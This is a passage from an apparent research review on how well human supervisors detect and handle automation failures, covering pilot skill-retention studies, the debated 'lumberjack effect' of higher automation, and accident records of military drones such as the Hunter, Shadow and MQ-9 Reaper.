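The figure of −0.513 can't be applied directly to a remote control room. A driver who looks away still feels the car brake or drift, and has a strong personal reason to look back. A drone pilot has neither that feedback nor that incentive, which might make remote supervision worse. But the pilot may need to watch several screens, so a glance away from the flight display could be a glance at the engine readings. The effect probably has the same direction for crews who monitor continuously, but it is little evidence about Waymo's remote assistants,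 who do not monitor the cars.

### What airline pilots had kept and what had faded

Noticing a failure does little good if the supervisor no longer knows how to respond. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that this problem is especially common in armed forces, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never actually perform, and in automated systems that rarely require manual skills.

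Short periods of automation seem to do little harm. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three simulator tasks for ten minutes at a time and found no significant loss of performance when people resumed manual control. A career spent with automation may have different effects, and the best evidence on those comes from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*.

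In the study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, flew test sessions in a full flight simulator at NASA. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and takes the aircraft from one leg to the next. All 16 had once had considerable practice flying by hand with only the basic instruments, but only two still practised it at least sometimes, and none kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons.

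Casner and colleagues had each pilot fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. They varied how much automation the pilots could use. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

Manual flying skills had held up fairly well, and Casner and colleagues describe them as rusty rather than lost. During the arrival, pilots strayed from an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% of the time with the autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots, a moderate loss of skill might easily go undetected. Pilots had more trouble in the busy missed approach. In one of the manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

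The pilots' navigation skills had declined more. Without the flight management computer, they could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next.

| Task without the flight management computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
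| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one of the 16 pilots got through the whole exercise without any of these errors.

Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have announced them. The pilots noticed almost all the failures, speaking up about a problem in 47 of the 48 cases, but they handled them less well. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of those who did check. When the heading indicator was wrong, seven pilots never worked out the problem.

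The third failure made every airspeed reading wrong, so the pilots had no correct reading to compare the others with. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times before resolving the problem.

These pilots were flying an aircraft in an experiment and presumably expected something to happen, so their success in noticing failures is weak evidence that a bored supervisor would notice them. But because the pilots did notice the failures, better detection alone would not have been enough. Their simulator training may not have helped much. Pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines practise only a few familiar failures. The pipeline operators in Edmonton had the same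 problem with their routine simulator training.

The results only partly fit Bainbridge's account. She expected pilots to quickly lose the fine judgement of how strongly to act on the controls, but these pilots had largely kept it. They had trouble knowing where the aircraft was and working out what had gone wrong, which supports her argument about knowledge. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues had found the same pattern. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had largely kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

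Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once and had no similar group who had flown without automation, so they had to infer that the skills had faded. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instruments. The four-month experiment did measure a change, but in people who had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots can still follow what the automation is doing.

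Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep the skill by following along with the flight. They interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' minds had wandered 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand with only the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading failed (0.76). Inattention over the years may have weakened their skills, or they may have done worse only because they were inattentive that day. A correlation among 16 people isn't enough to tell which.

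This pattern is worrying for remote operations because the skills that lasted are the ones a supervisor needs least. The crew of a pre-programmed drone may have no joystick but still has to know where the aircraft is, what it will do next and which readings to trust. Casner and colleagues also warn that their encouraging result for manual flying depends on pilots having mastered manual flying first, so it is no reason for confidence about remote supervisors who start their careers on a highly automated ground station.

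### Testing supervisors in real working conditions

The experiments show that people can monitor badly and forget how to diagnose a failure, but the experiments don't measure *m* in a working control room. Measuring it would require detection rates for professionals over full shifts, with failures as frequent as in normal operation.

Such data would take a long time to collect because researchers need roughly 100 failures to estimate a detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If each supervisor has one failure every three years, researchers would have to follow 300 supervisors for a year. They could add artificial failures to speed this up, but the supervisors would soon learn to expect them.

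A full-shift simulator study could avoid part of this problem by giving each professional only one failure, several hours into the shift, since a second would not be a surprise. Another group should control the same process by hand and meet the same failure, because the middle claim is about whether supervisors do worse than people in control. The researchers should record false alarms and eye movements as well as hits, to distinguish a supervisor who did not look from one who looked and decided that nothing was wrong. Repeating the study with failures once an hour, once a shift and once a month would show whether detection keeps getting worse as failures become rarer. The existing laboratory results may be a reasonable guide if detection levels off, but if it keeps getting worse, they overstate how often supervisors notice rare failures.

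Measuring whether supervisors keep their skills requires a different kind of study. Employers would test supervisors on navigation and diagnosis, as well as manual control, when they finish training and every year afterward. Only some supervisors would get regular practice, so that researchers could tell whether supervisors had forgotten skills or lacked them from the start.

Companies that run remote operations may already have some of the data on how well supervisors notice failures. A drone's link carries its sensor readings to the ground and the crew's commands back, so a company with a large fleet could measure the time between a fault first appearing in its logs and someone acting on it.

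## Whether a higher degree of automation makes failures harder to handle

A company that runs drones usually has autopilots already and must decide whether the software should also diagnose an engine fault, propose a landing field or fly there without an operator's approval. The lumberjack effect is the prediction that adding such automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

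In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens, who coined the term, attributes the effect to the same losses of attention, understanding and manual skill that Bainbridge and Endsley described. He adds that people tend to remember their own actions better than actions they have only watched. He expects people to respond worst the first time the automation fails, because nobody anticipates it.

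### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, but few of the original papers reported any, so the researchers used ranks instead.

They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control at 0. (None of the experiments compared systems that cannot be ranked, such as one with full diagnosis and one with a short list of options.) Then they ranked the same conditions by result, for example by how well people performed after a failure. Two conditions tied in this second ranking unless the difference between their results was statistically significant.

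Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions in an experiment. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the higher result, and *D* the number in which it had the lower one. Let *A* be the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and *B* the number that differ in result. The version of tau that allows for ties, which fits the published values, is

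τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *B*).

τ is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For example, three groups of crews might fly drones with low, medium and high degrees of automation. If the third group does significantly worse after a failure than each of the other two, which tie, then *C* = 0, *D* = 2, *A* = 3 and *B* = 2, so τ = −2/√6, or about −0.82.

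Finally, the researchers averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

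The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. Twelve of the sixteen experiments showed it, three showed no relationship and one showed the reverse. The evidence is weaker for failure performance, where five of the nine experiments pointed to harm, and for situation awareness, where five of eleven pointed to a loss, four to no change and two to a gain. An ordinary two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give *p*-values of about 0.06 for the average effect on failure performance and 0.10 for the average effect on situation awareness.

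The meta-analysis also defined "failure performance" narrowly, as what happened when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand again. If the power-line drone's autopilot shuts down and the pilot has to fly, that counts as a failure. If the software picks a bad landing field and the pilot approves it, the mistake would instead count as a sign of poor situation awareness. The average of −0.34 therefore doesn't measure whether supervisors overlook wrong advice more often when the degree of automation is higher.

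The ranks also leave out the size of each effect. Tau can be −1 if people with the more automated system crash every time, but also if they respond one second later and the difference is significant. A large difference in an experiment with few participants may not reach significance and so count as a tie. The method can therefore exaggerate small effects and hide large ones, and the researchers acknowledged that it may have led them to underestimate some trends. The average also gives all experiments equal weight, whatever their size.

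The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. They had learned the task for the experiment, often in a few hours, and had little skill to lose. None had received training in which the automation was made to fail. Earlier research had found that such training changes how people use automation.

### The supposed jump between analysing and choosing

The most influential claim from the meta-analysis is that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation selects an action as well as analysing information. The researchers based this on six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation. The average tau for failure performance in those six was −0.90, far below the overall −0.34.

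But only two of the six experiments measured failure performance. One, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2011, had a tau of −1, and the other, by the same researchers in 2012, had a tau of −0.82. The −0.90 is the average of the two. These two experiments also contribute heavily to the overall result, because the other seven average only about −0.17.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a remote space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an alarm came on. The student had to find the cause and order the right repair, then control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record carbon dioxide readings and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

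One group worked without help, and the other three each had a different aid. The first aid diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried them out once the student had agreed. Everyone worked by hand for a first block of 40 minutes. The aided groups then used their aids for three blocks and worked by hand again in the fifth. Each block contained six faults, and the fourth ended with a seventh, which every aid misdiagnosed while still giving its usual kind of help.

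| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault while the aid worked | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Time with oxygen out of range while the aid worked | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The benefit in routine operation is clear, though mainly for the most automated aid. The harm is less clear. Once they no longer had the aids, students in all three groups diagnosed faults faster than at the start and about as accurately. The only loss was in keeping the oxygen in range, where the group with the most automated aid had become slightly worse since the first block, while the two groups with lesser aids had improved considerably. Manzey and colleagues tested this difference by pooling the two groups with lesser aids, and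 described the evidence as weak. The meta-analysis includes this result as a tau of −0.82.

In one of the two experiments behind the −0.90, students whose aid chose the actions returned to manual control about as well as those whose aid only diagnosed the fault. Students did worse when the aid also carried out the actions, which took away their practice at controlling the oxygen. This suggests that harm begins when automation carries out actions, one stage later than the meta-analysis proposed.

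When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. The degree of automation did not significantly affect how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, although with 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and apparently looked at the readings without taking them in.

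Experiments on wrong advice, which the meta-analysis did not count as failure performance, give better evidence for a jump. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001, in which airline pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that made recommendations did more harm. Pilots often followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found in 2007 that wrong advice on military command decisions also did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

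The experiment in *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* also found that, when the automation was unreliable, people took longer to detect an approaching collision if it had been doing more than gathering information. People who knew less about the aircraft's altitudes and destinations were slower, and this statistically accounted for the difference. However, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people returned to manual control better after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it, and that these people had spent more time checking the diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make that result difficult to interpret.

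Together, these experiments make a jump plausible when an aid gives wrong advice, at least if it recommends a single course of action. The −0.90 adds very little evidence for one.

### How the experiments on remote tasks fit

Four of the 18 experiments involved controlling something at a distance. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) studied people routing unmanned aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell (2007) studied people supervising several unmanned aircraft, and Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied people working with a remotely controlled robot. The fourth experiment used a simulated robot arm in space. The table gives the tau for each experiment.

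| Remote task | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing unmanned aircraft | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Supervising several unmanned aircraft | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Remotely controlled robot | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Robot arm in space | +1 | Not measured | −1 |

The two robot experiments fit the lumberjack effect, but the two aircraft experiments do not. In the routing experiment, a higher degree of automation made performance significantly worse even though nothing had failed. This contradicts the part of the effect with the best support elsewhere, that more automation improves routine performance.

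However, the aircraft experiments were very small. Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, points out that the routing experiment had six participants and the other had three for each degree of automation. She thinks their trends support the effect. In the routing experiment, people responded more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16). In the other experiment, performance was worse when the automation acted unless the person objected, especially if the aircraft needed many changes of plan (*p* = 0.07). Endsley is right that a coding of 0 hides these trends. But an experiment with six people can't establish much, and if the second trend is real, it may be another case of more automation making routine work worse.

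The robot arm experiment is the best demonstration of the effect in a remote task, although the table gives no value for its failure performance. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, 36 people moved a simulated arm to a target while avoiding obstacles. They had to combine the views from three cameras, a difficult skill that astronauts need a lot of training to learn.

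According to Wickens, who helped run the experiment, people worked by hand, with the help of an orange line on the screen that marked the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with automation that never failed, then did six more trials without a fault. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates. The line led into a table, the autopilot followed it, and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. People working by hand received the same wrong coordinates.

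While the automation worked, people were faster and more accurate with the line than by hand, and better still with the autopilot. When the coordinates were wrong, people using the autopilot hit the table or entered forbidden areas more often, while those with only the line did little worse than people working by hand. This is almost exactly what the lumberjack effect predicts, and a remote supervisor might well face the same kind of failure, with a machine following bad data. But the participants were new to the task, and two safeguards failed at once.

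These four results come from tasks too different to average into a single verdict on remote operation. In the experiment with the clearest harm, the arm could hit something within seconds, and the person had to work out its position from camera views. A pilot whose drone is cruising well above the trees has more time to react.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

If the effect depends on inexperienced people doing simple tasks, it may be a poor guide to a professional control room. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with eight three-person crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power station. Each crew worked through operating procedures under four arrangements. In one, the computer system left the steps to the crew, and in the other three it carried out progressively more of the work.

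Each scenario began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the crew could fix this by closing a second valve in the same line. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as an electrical fault or a leak, then activated the pressure relief system. Later the reactor shut down automatically and the stuck valve caused trouble again. If the crew did not close off the line quickly, the plant could cool too fast and lose coolant.

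The degree of automation had no significant effect on how well or how quickly crews dealt with the valve, or on their workload. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Whether that was a fair test

Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, Wickens and Onnasch among them, replied with Angelina Sebok in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They first object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant got stuck, but the computer system that guided the crews kept working, and more help from a working system might well make a broken valve easier to deal with. They argue that a test of the lumberjack effect would have required the computer system itself to become unavailable or suggest wrong steps.

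This objection is only partly convincing. Skraaning and Jamieson later explained that the stuck valve prevented the automation from continuing to the next step, so the crews did lose its help. Endsley, who criticised the experiment on other grounds, agreed with them on this because many real automation failures happen that way. But automation that stops at a blocked step presumably makes it obvious that something is wrong, whereas the robot arm's autopilot kept moving the arm towards the table. The nuclear experiment is therefore a reasonable test of how crews cope when automation stops, but it provides little evidence about how they cope when it continues with an error.

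The lack of a routine measure is a simpler problem. Jamieson and Skraaning state that they measured only failure performance, which is half of the effect. Even that is unclear, because their 2018 comparison of studies lists the performance result from what appears to be the same experiment under routine performance and leaves the failure column blank. Routine performance may be the better category if the crews were using working automation to manage a malfunctioning plant.

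Wickens and colleagues also dispute the result for situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight features of the plant had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, the crew may have worked out what they had not understood when they needed to.

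Skraaning and Jamieson explain that they wanted to avoid interrupting the crews, and that the questionnaire was developed from an earlier measure based on where operators looked. They also note that the meta-analysis accepted loose evidence about awareness, since it counted people's errors. That complaint about inconsistent standards is fair, but a question about importance still doesn't test whether the operators knew the state of the plant. The rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

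The crews reported more trouble staying in the loop as the automation did more. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the crews might have been unused to the new system or disliked it. The ratings are a reason to look for a problem in similar control rooms, but they do not show that the problem led to errors, since the crews performed about equally well under every arrangement.

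The test was also small, with only eight crews. When every crew works under two arrangements, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between arrangements. The test could easily have missed a smaller but still dangerous loss. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original test may have been weak, and repeated it with data from two further scenarios. They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%, and again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). That makes a large loss unlikely in this simulator, although a high *p*-value does not prove that an effect is zero. The psychologist Shayne Loft has suggested that both sides use Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour no effect over some effect.

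Every scenario also contained a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect another. Testing more crews would not fix this, and it matters because the lumberjack effect should be greatest when a failure is a surprise. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the solution to the stuck valve was far from obvious, since some crews never found it and others found it late or did not use it again. The task therefore stayed difficult, but the crews may still have expected the failure.

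In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the effect. They have a strong case on the meta-analysis, because only four of its 18 experiments used people other than students, and only one of those four has a value for failure performance. That experiment tested air traffic controllers with a conflict-detection aid, and its tau was 0. Endsley notes that the 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with the aid when it was unreliable, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

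However, professionals can show the effect too. The professional pilots who followed bad advice about ice in a full simulator did worse with the more automated aid. As further evidence, Endsley cites 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation and classifies 58% of them as cases where pilots were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. Like Strauch's cases, these show that the problem occurs in real work, but not whether a higher degree of automation makes it worse.

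Despite the dispute, it is reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect when automation keeps acting on a mistake and people have little time to notice. The evidence for the effect is much weaker when automation stops openly and hands over to trained people. Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to complex systems in real work.

### What later experiments have added

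In an air traffic control experiment published in 2025, 192 people had to keep simulated aircraft from coming too close to each other. A less automated aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while a more automated aid resolved them. Some people had one aid and some had both. Each person encountered only one failure, so earlier failures couldn't lead them to expect it.

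| Aids provided | What failed | Fraction who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

People with only highlighting missed the failure far more often than people whose automation resolved conflicts by itself. On a simple reading of the lumberjack effect, they should have coped best, because their automation did the least. The researchers suggest that they relied too much on the highlights to tell them where to look. Someone whose screen has no highlights presumably has to look over all the aircraft.

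The same thing could happen on the power-line flight. If software marks damaged pylons and the crew looks only at those, they will miss a frayed cable on an unmarked pylon. The degree of automation is low, because the software doesn't fly the drone or make decisions, but the crew depends on it completely to find damage.

Combining the two aids also had an advantage in the experiment. When automatic resolution failed to resolve a conflict but highlighting still worked, people noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had no highlighting. Adding automation made this failure easier to handle because the second aid helped people supervise the first. But when both aids failed together, people were worse off than with automatic resolution alone. Two aids that depend on the same radar data could easily fail together, so a designer would need to know how independent they are before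 relying on this benefit.

A 2022 master's thesis at Wright State University tested the lumberjack effect more directly, with a simulated task of supervising drones at three degrees of automation. The automation worked for one group and failed for another. Performance depended on both the degree of automation and its reliability, but the two did not interact. Under the lumberjack effect they should have, because a higher degree would help the first group and hurt the second. This result is evidence against the effect in a task close to remote operation, though a single thesis can't outweigh the other experiments.

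Wickens describes another air traffic experiment, by Fitri Trapsilawati, on the effect of design. All 48 participants had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to avoid conflicts and was right until it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights from the side. The aid's first failure greatly reduced performance, but the drop was much smaller for participants with the extra display, who also knew more about the traffic. The display did not reduce the aid's benefit while the aid was working.

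This supports the view that better feedback can make a failure easier to handle without reducing automation. The experiment does not show whether feedback removes the lumberjack effect, because it did not include a failure of a less automated aid. Wickens acknowledges that "the full experiment remains to be done".

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026) argues that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only with trained operators in limited tasks, so nobody knows whether it holds for untrained people who use generative AI for almost anything. But in most of the 18 experiments, the trained operators were students who had practised for a few hours, so the effect is also uncertain for professionals.

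### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The missing experiment would test professional remote operators and vary only how much the automation does. Drone crews, for example, could be divided into four groups. One would work by hand, one would get a diagnosis of each fault, one would get a diagnosis and a recommended action, and one would use a system that acts unless the crew objects. After several hours without a failure, the three groups with automation would get the same wrong diagnosis, and the crews working by hand would get a sensor reading that points to it.

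A failure surprises a crew only the first time, so the researchers would need separate crews for each arrangement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mishandled failures from 30% to 50%, they would need about 93 crews in each group. If they measured response time instead, and expected a difference of half a standard deviation, about 64 per group would be enough. Four groups would then require 256 crews. No single employer is likely to spare that many, but several companies could run the same scenario in their own simulators and combine the results.

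Researchers should repeat the experiment with automation that signals when it has stopped, because the nuclear crews and the robot arm's operators may have differed mainly in the kind of failure they faced. If more automation is harmful only when it gives no sign of an error, both sides could be right about their own experiments. Giving half of each group a display of the data that the automation uses would show whether better feedback removes the harm or only reduces it.

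Studies should also report how much worse people do when automation fails, in seconds and percentages, because a rank correlation cannot show whether the gain during normal operation is worth the loss during failures. Suppose that with a lower degree of automation, people make 4 harmful errors per 100,000 hours while it works and 100 while it has failed. With a higher degree, they make 2 and 200. This is a clear lumberjack effect, but if both systems spend the same share of time in a failed state, the more automated one produces fewer errors overall as long as that share is less than about 2%.

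## What the accident records of unmanned aircraft show

Laboratory and simulator studies show how people cope with staged failures, but not how often such failures destroy real aircraft. Accident records can partly fill that gap. The US armed services bought drones for similar reconnaissance work but automated them to very different degrees, which is about as close to a natural experiment as remote operation offers. In the early 2000s, Army pilots stood beside the runway and landed the Hunter with a hand-held controller, while Air Force pilots landed the Predator from a ground station, using a joystick and the view from a forward camera. The Army's Shadow and the Air Force's Global Hawk landed automatically.

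### Landing by hand and landing automatically

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the FAA, reviews the military services' accident records. The Hunter and the Shadow are the most useful pair to compare because their crews controlled them in much the same way in flight. A pilot in a ground station selected an altitude, heading and airspeed, and the aircraft held them.

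The Hunter and the Shadow differed mainly in how they took off and landed. The Hunter's external pilot flew it by eye, as a hobbyist flies a model aeroplane. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, its left was the pilot's right, so the steering seemed reversed. The Shadow took off from a launcher, and an automatic system landed it, usually without the pilot doing anything. The crew in the ground station could not see the landing, so they relied on an observer outside to tell them when the aircraft was down and they could stop the engine.

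| | Hunter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 32 | 24 |
| Accidents involving human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |
| External pilot's errors in landing | 7 | None |
| External pilot's errors in take-off | 3 | None |
| Accidents involving the automatic landing system | None | 6 (25%) |
| Accidents involving other aircraft failures | 16 (50%) | 10 (42%) |

The share of accidents involving human factors was more than twice as high for the Hunter as for the Shadow, and the difference comes from the tasks that the Army had automated on the Shadow. Without the ten take-off and landing errors, five of the remaining 22 Hunter accidents (23%) involved human factors, almost the same share as for the Shadow. This fits the argument that operators can't make landing errors when landing is automated.

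However, the automatic landing system played a part in 25% of the Shadow's accidents, while external pilots' landing errors played a part in 22% of the Hunter's. Landing problems contributed to a similar share of accidents with and without automation, but the Shadow's were attributed to the landing system instead of the pilot.

These percentages are shares of accidents, not accident rates, because Williams gives neither flight hours nor numbers of landings for the two aircraft. The Shadow's landing system was much safer than the Hunter's pilots if the Shadow made ten times as many landings as the Hunter, but much more dangerous if it made a tenth as many.

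The aircraft differed in other ways. The Hunter had two engines, weighed 1,600 pounds and cost $1.2 million, while the Shadow weighed 330 pounds and cost $325,000. Williams notes that cheaper drones tend to have less reliable parts and fewer backups, and that small aircraft cope worse with rain and ice. More mechanical accidents would lower the share of Shadow accidents involving human factors, even if its crews were no better. The records are also thin. The Army had only recently begun to classify drones as aircraft rather than vehicles, and some reports consisted of a single sentence, so Williams had to rely partly on personal judgement.

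*Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) cites a review of drone accidents up to 2003 that gives accident rates for some of the other aircraft. Multiplying each aircraft's rate by Williams's figure for the share of its accidents that involved human factors gives a rough rate of such accidents.

| | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Human-factors share | Implied human-factors accidents per 100,000 hours |
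|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 334 | 28% | 95 |
| Hunter | 55 | 47% | 26 |
| Predator | 32 | 67% | 21 |

The Predator has the worst record by share and the Pioneer, a Navy and Marine Corps drone, has the best, but ranking them by rate reverses the order. These estimates are crude because the rates and shares come from different sets of accidents. External pilots landed both the Pioneer and the Hunter, yet the Pioneer had six times as many accidents per hour as the Hunter. If two aircraft landed by hand can differ that much, other differences between the Hunter and the Shadow could easily hide the effect of automatic landing.

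### Automation that worked as designed

Some of the accidents that Williams describes happened because the automation worked as designed. In November 2000, a Navy Fire Scout helicopter was hovering at 500 feet when its operators commanded it to land. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its radar altimeter showed a height of 2 feet. After the helicopter descended 2 feet, the control system treated it as landed and shut down the engine.

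In December 1999, a Global Hawk landed at an alternate airfield because of a minor temperature problem in its electronics compartment. The crew then commanded it to taxi, not knowing that a bug in the planning software had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the mission plan for that point. The aircraft accelerated until it could not make a turn, ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

The crews' commands were reasonable in both cases. One error was in how someone had handled a helicopter and the other in how someone had written software, so a list of pilot errors would include neither. Williams attributes both accidents to human factors or human error, so the records show that automation moved some errors to people who were not flying the aircraft. Writing and validating a Global Hawk mission plan normally took three to five weeks, but this process did not catch the wrong speed.

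Better design might have prevented either accident without reducing automation. Williams recommends showing the crew the intended taxi speed before the aircraft moves. The Fire Scout could have checked its radar altimeter against another source of height before stopping the engine. But these cases don't show how common such accidents are. Williams had only three accident reports for the Global Hawk. One accident was attributed to a fuel nozzle, and the report on another had too little information to classify it.

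### Accidents at the handover

Unlike a crewed aircraft, a drone can change control stations in mid-flight. On a Predator mission, one crew normally handles takeoff, hands the aircraft to a mission crew, and takes it back for landing. On each Hunter flight, the crew in the ground station and the external pilot also passed control to each other. At every handover, the people taking control need to know which commands and settings the aircraft is about to receive.

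In one Hunter accident, the external pilot took over without finishing the control box checks and did not notice that a switch was in the wrong position. In another, a member of the ground crew had turned off the autopilot. The pilot in the ground station normally flew with it on, had no display of its status, and did not notice it was off.

In another accident, the automatic landing system failed and damaged a Shadow, and the crew sent the aircraft a command to stop its engine. Its broken antenna did not receive the command, so the command stayed active in the ground station's software, which had received no acknowledgement. When the same station took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, it sent the command to that aircraft, whose engine stopped, causing it to crash. Williams classifies the accident as both a procedural error, because the crew had skipped steps on a checklist,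 and a display problem, because nothing clearly showed them that the command was still active.

During a Predator handover, a crew carried out checklist steps in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. The aircraft dived into the ground. During a Coast Guard test of an Altair drone, the control station taking over had a fuel switch in the wrong position and the engine stopped. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine.

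Similar accidents still happen with the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. In August 2023, a Reaper was returning to Kanoya Air Base in Japan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high on the approach, so the pilot landed it by hand.

| Seconds after touchdown | What happened |
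|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft touches down normally, and the pilot moves the throttle lever to idle |
| 3 | The radio link fails, and the aircraft applies full power to climb away |
| 12 | The aircraft lifts off, with the lever on the ground still at idle |
| 18 | The link returns, and the engine drops to idle to match the lever |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot moves the lever fully forward and pitches the nose up steeply, which worsens the stall |
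| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

The automation worked correctly while the link was down. The crew had 15 seconds to move the lever to match it or to switch off the ground antenna so that control could not return to them, but they did neither. The investigators named the loss of the link and the crew's omission as the two causes of the crash, which destroyed a $21.5 million aircraft.

Six months later, another Reaper crashed in Africa after an automatic take-off. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* recounts, the automation set the engine to full power, but the pilot left the throttle lever at idle instead of moving it forward as the checklist required. When the pilot switched to manual control 21 seconds after take-off, power dropped. The sensor operator thought they had a mechanical failure, and the pilot took another 22 seconds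 to start moving the lever. A simulator test showed that the pilot could probably have saved the aircraft by responding within 18 seconds.

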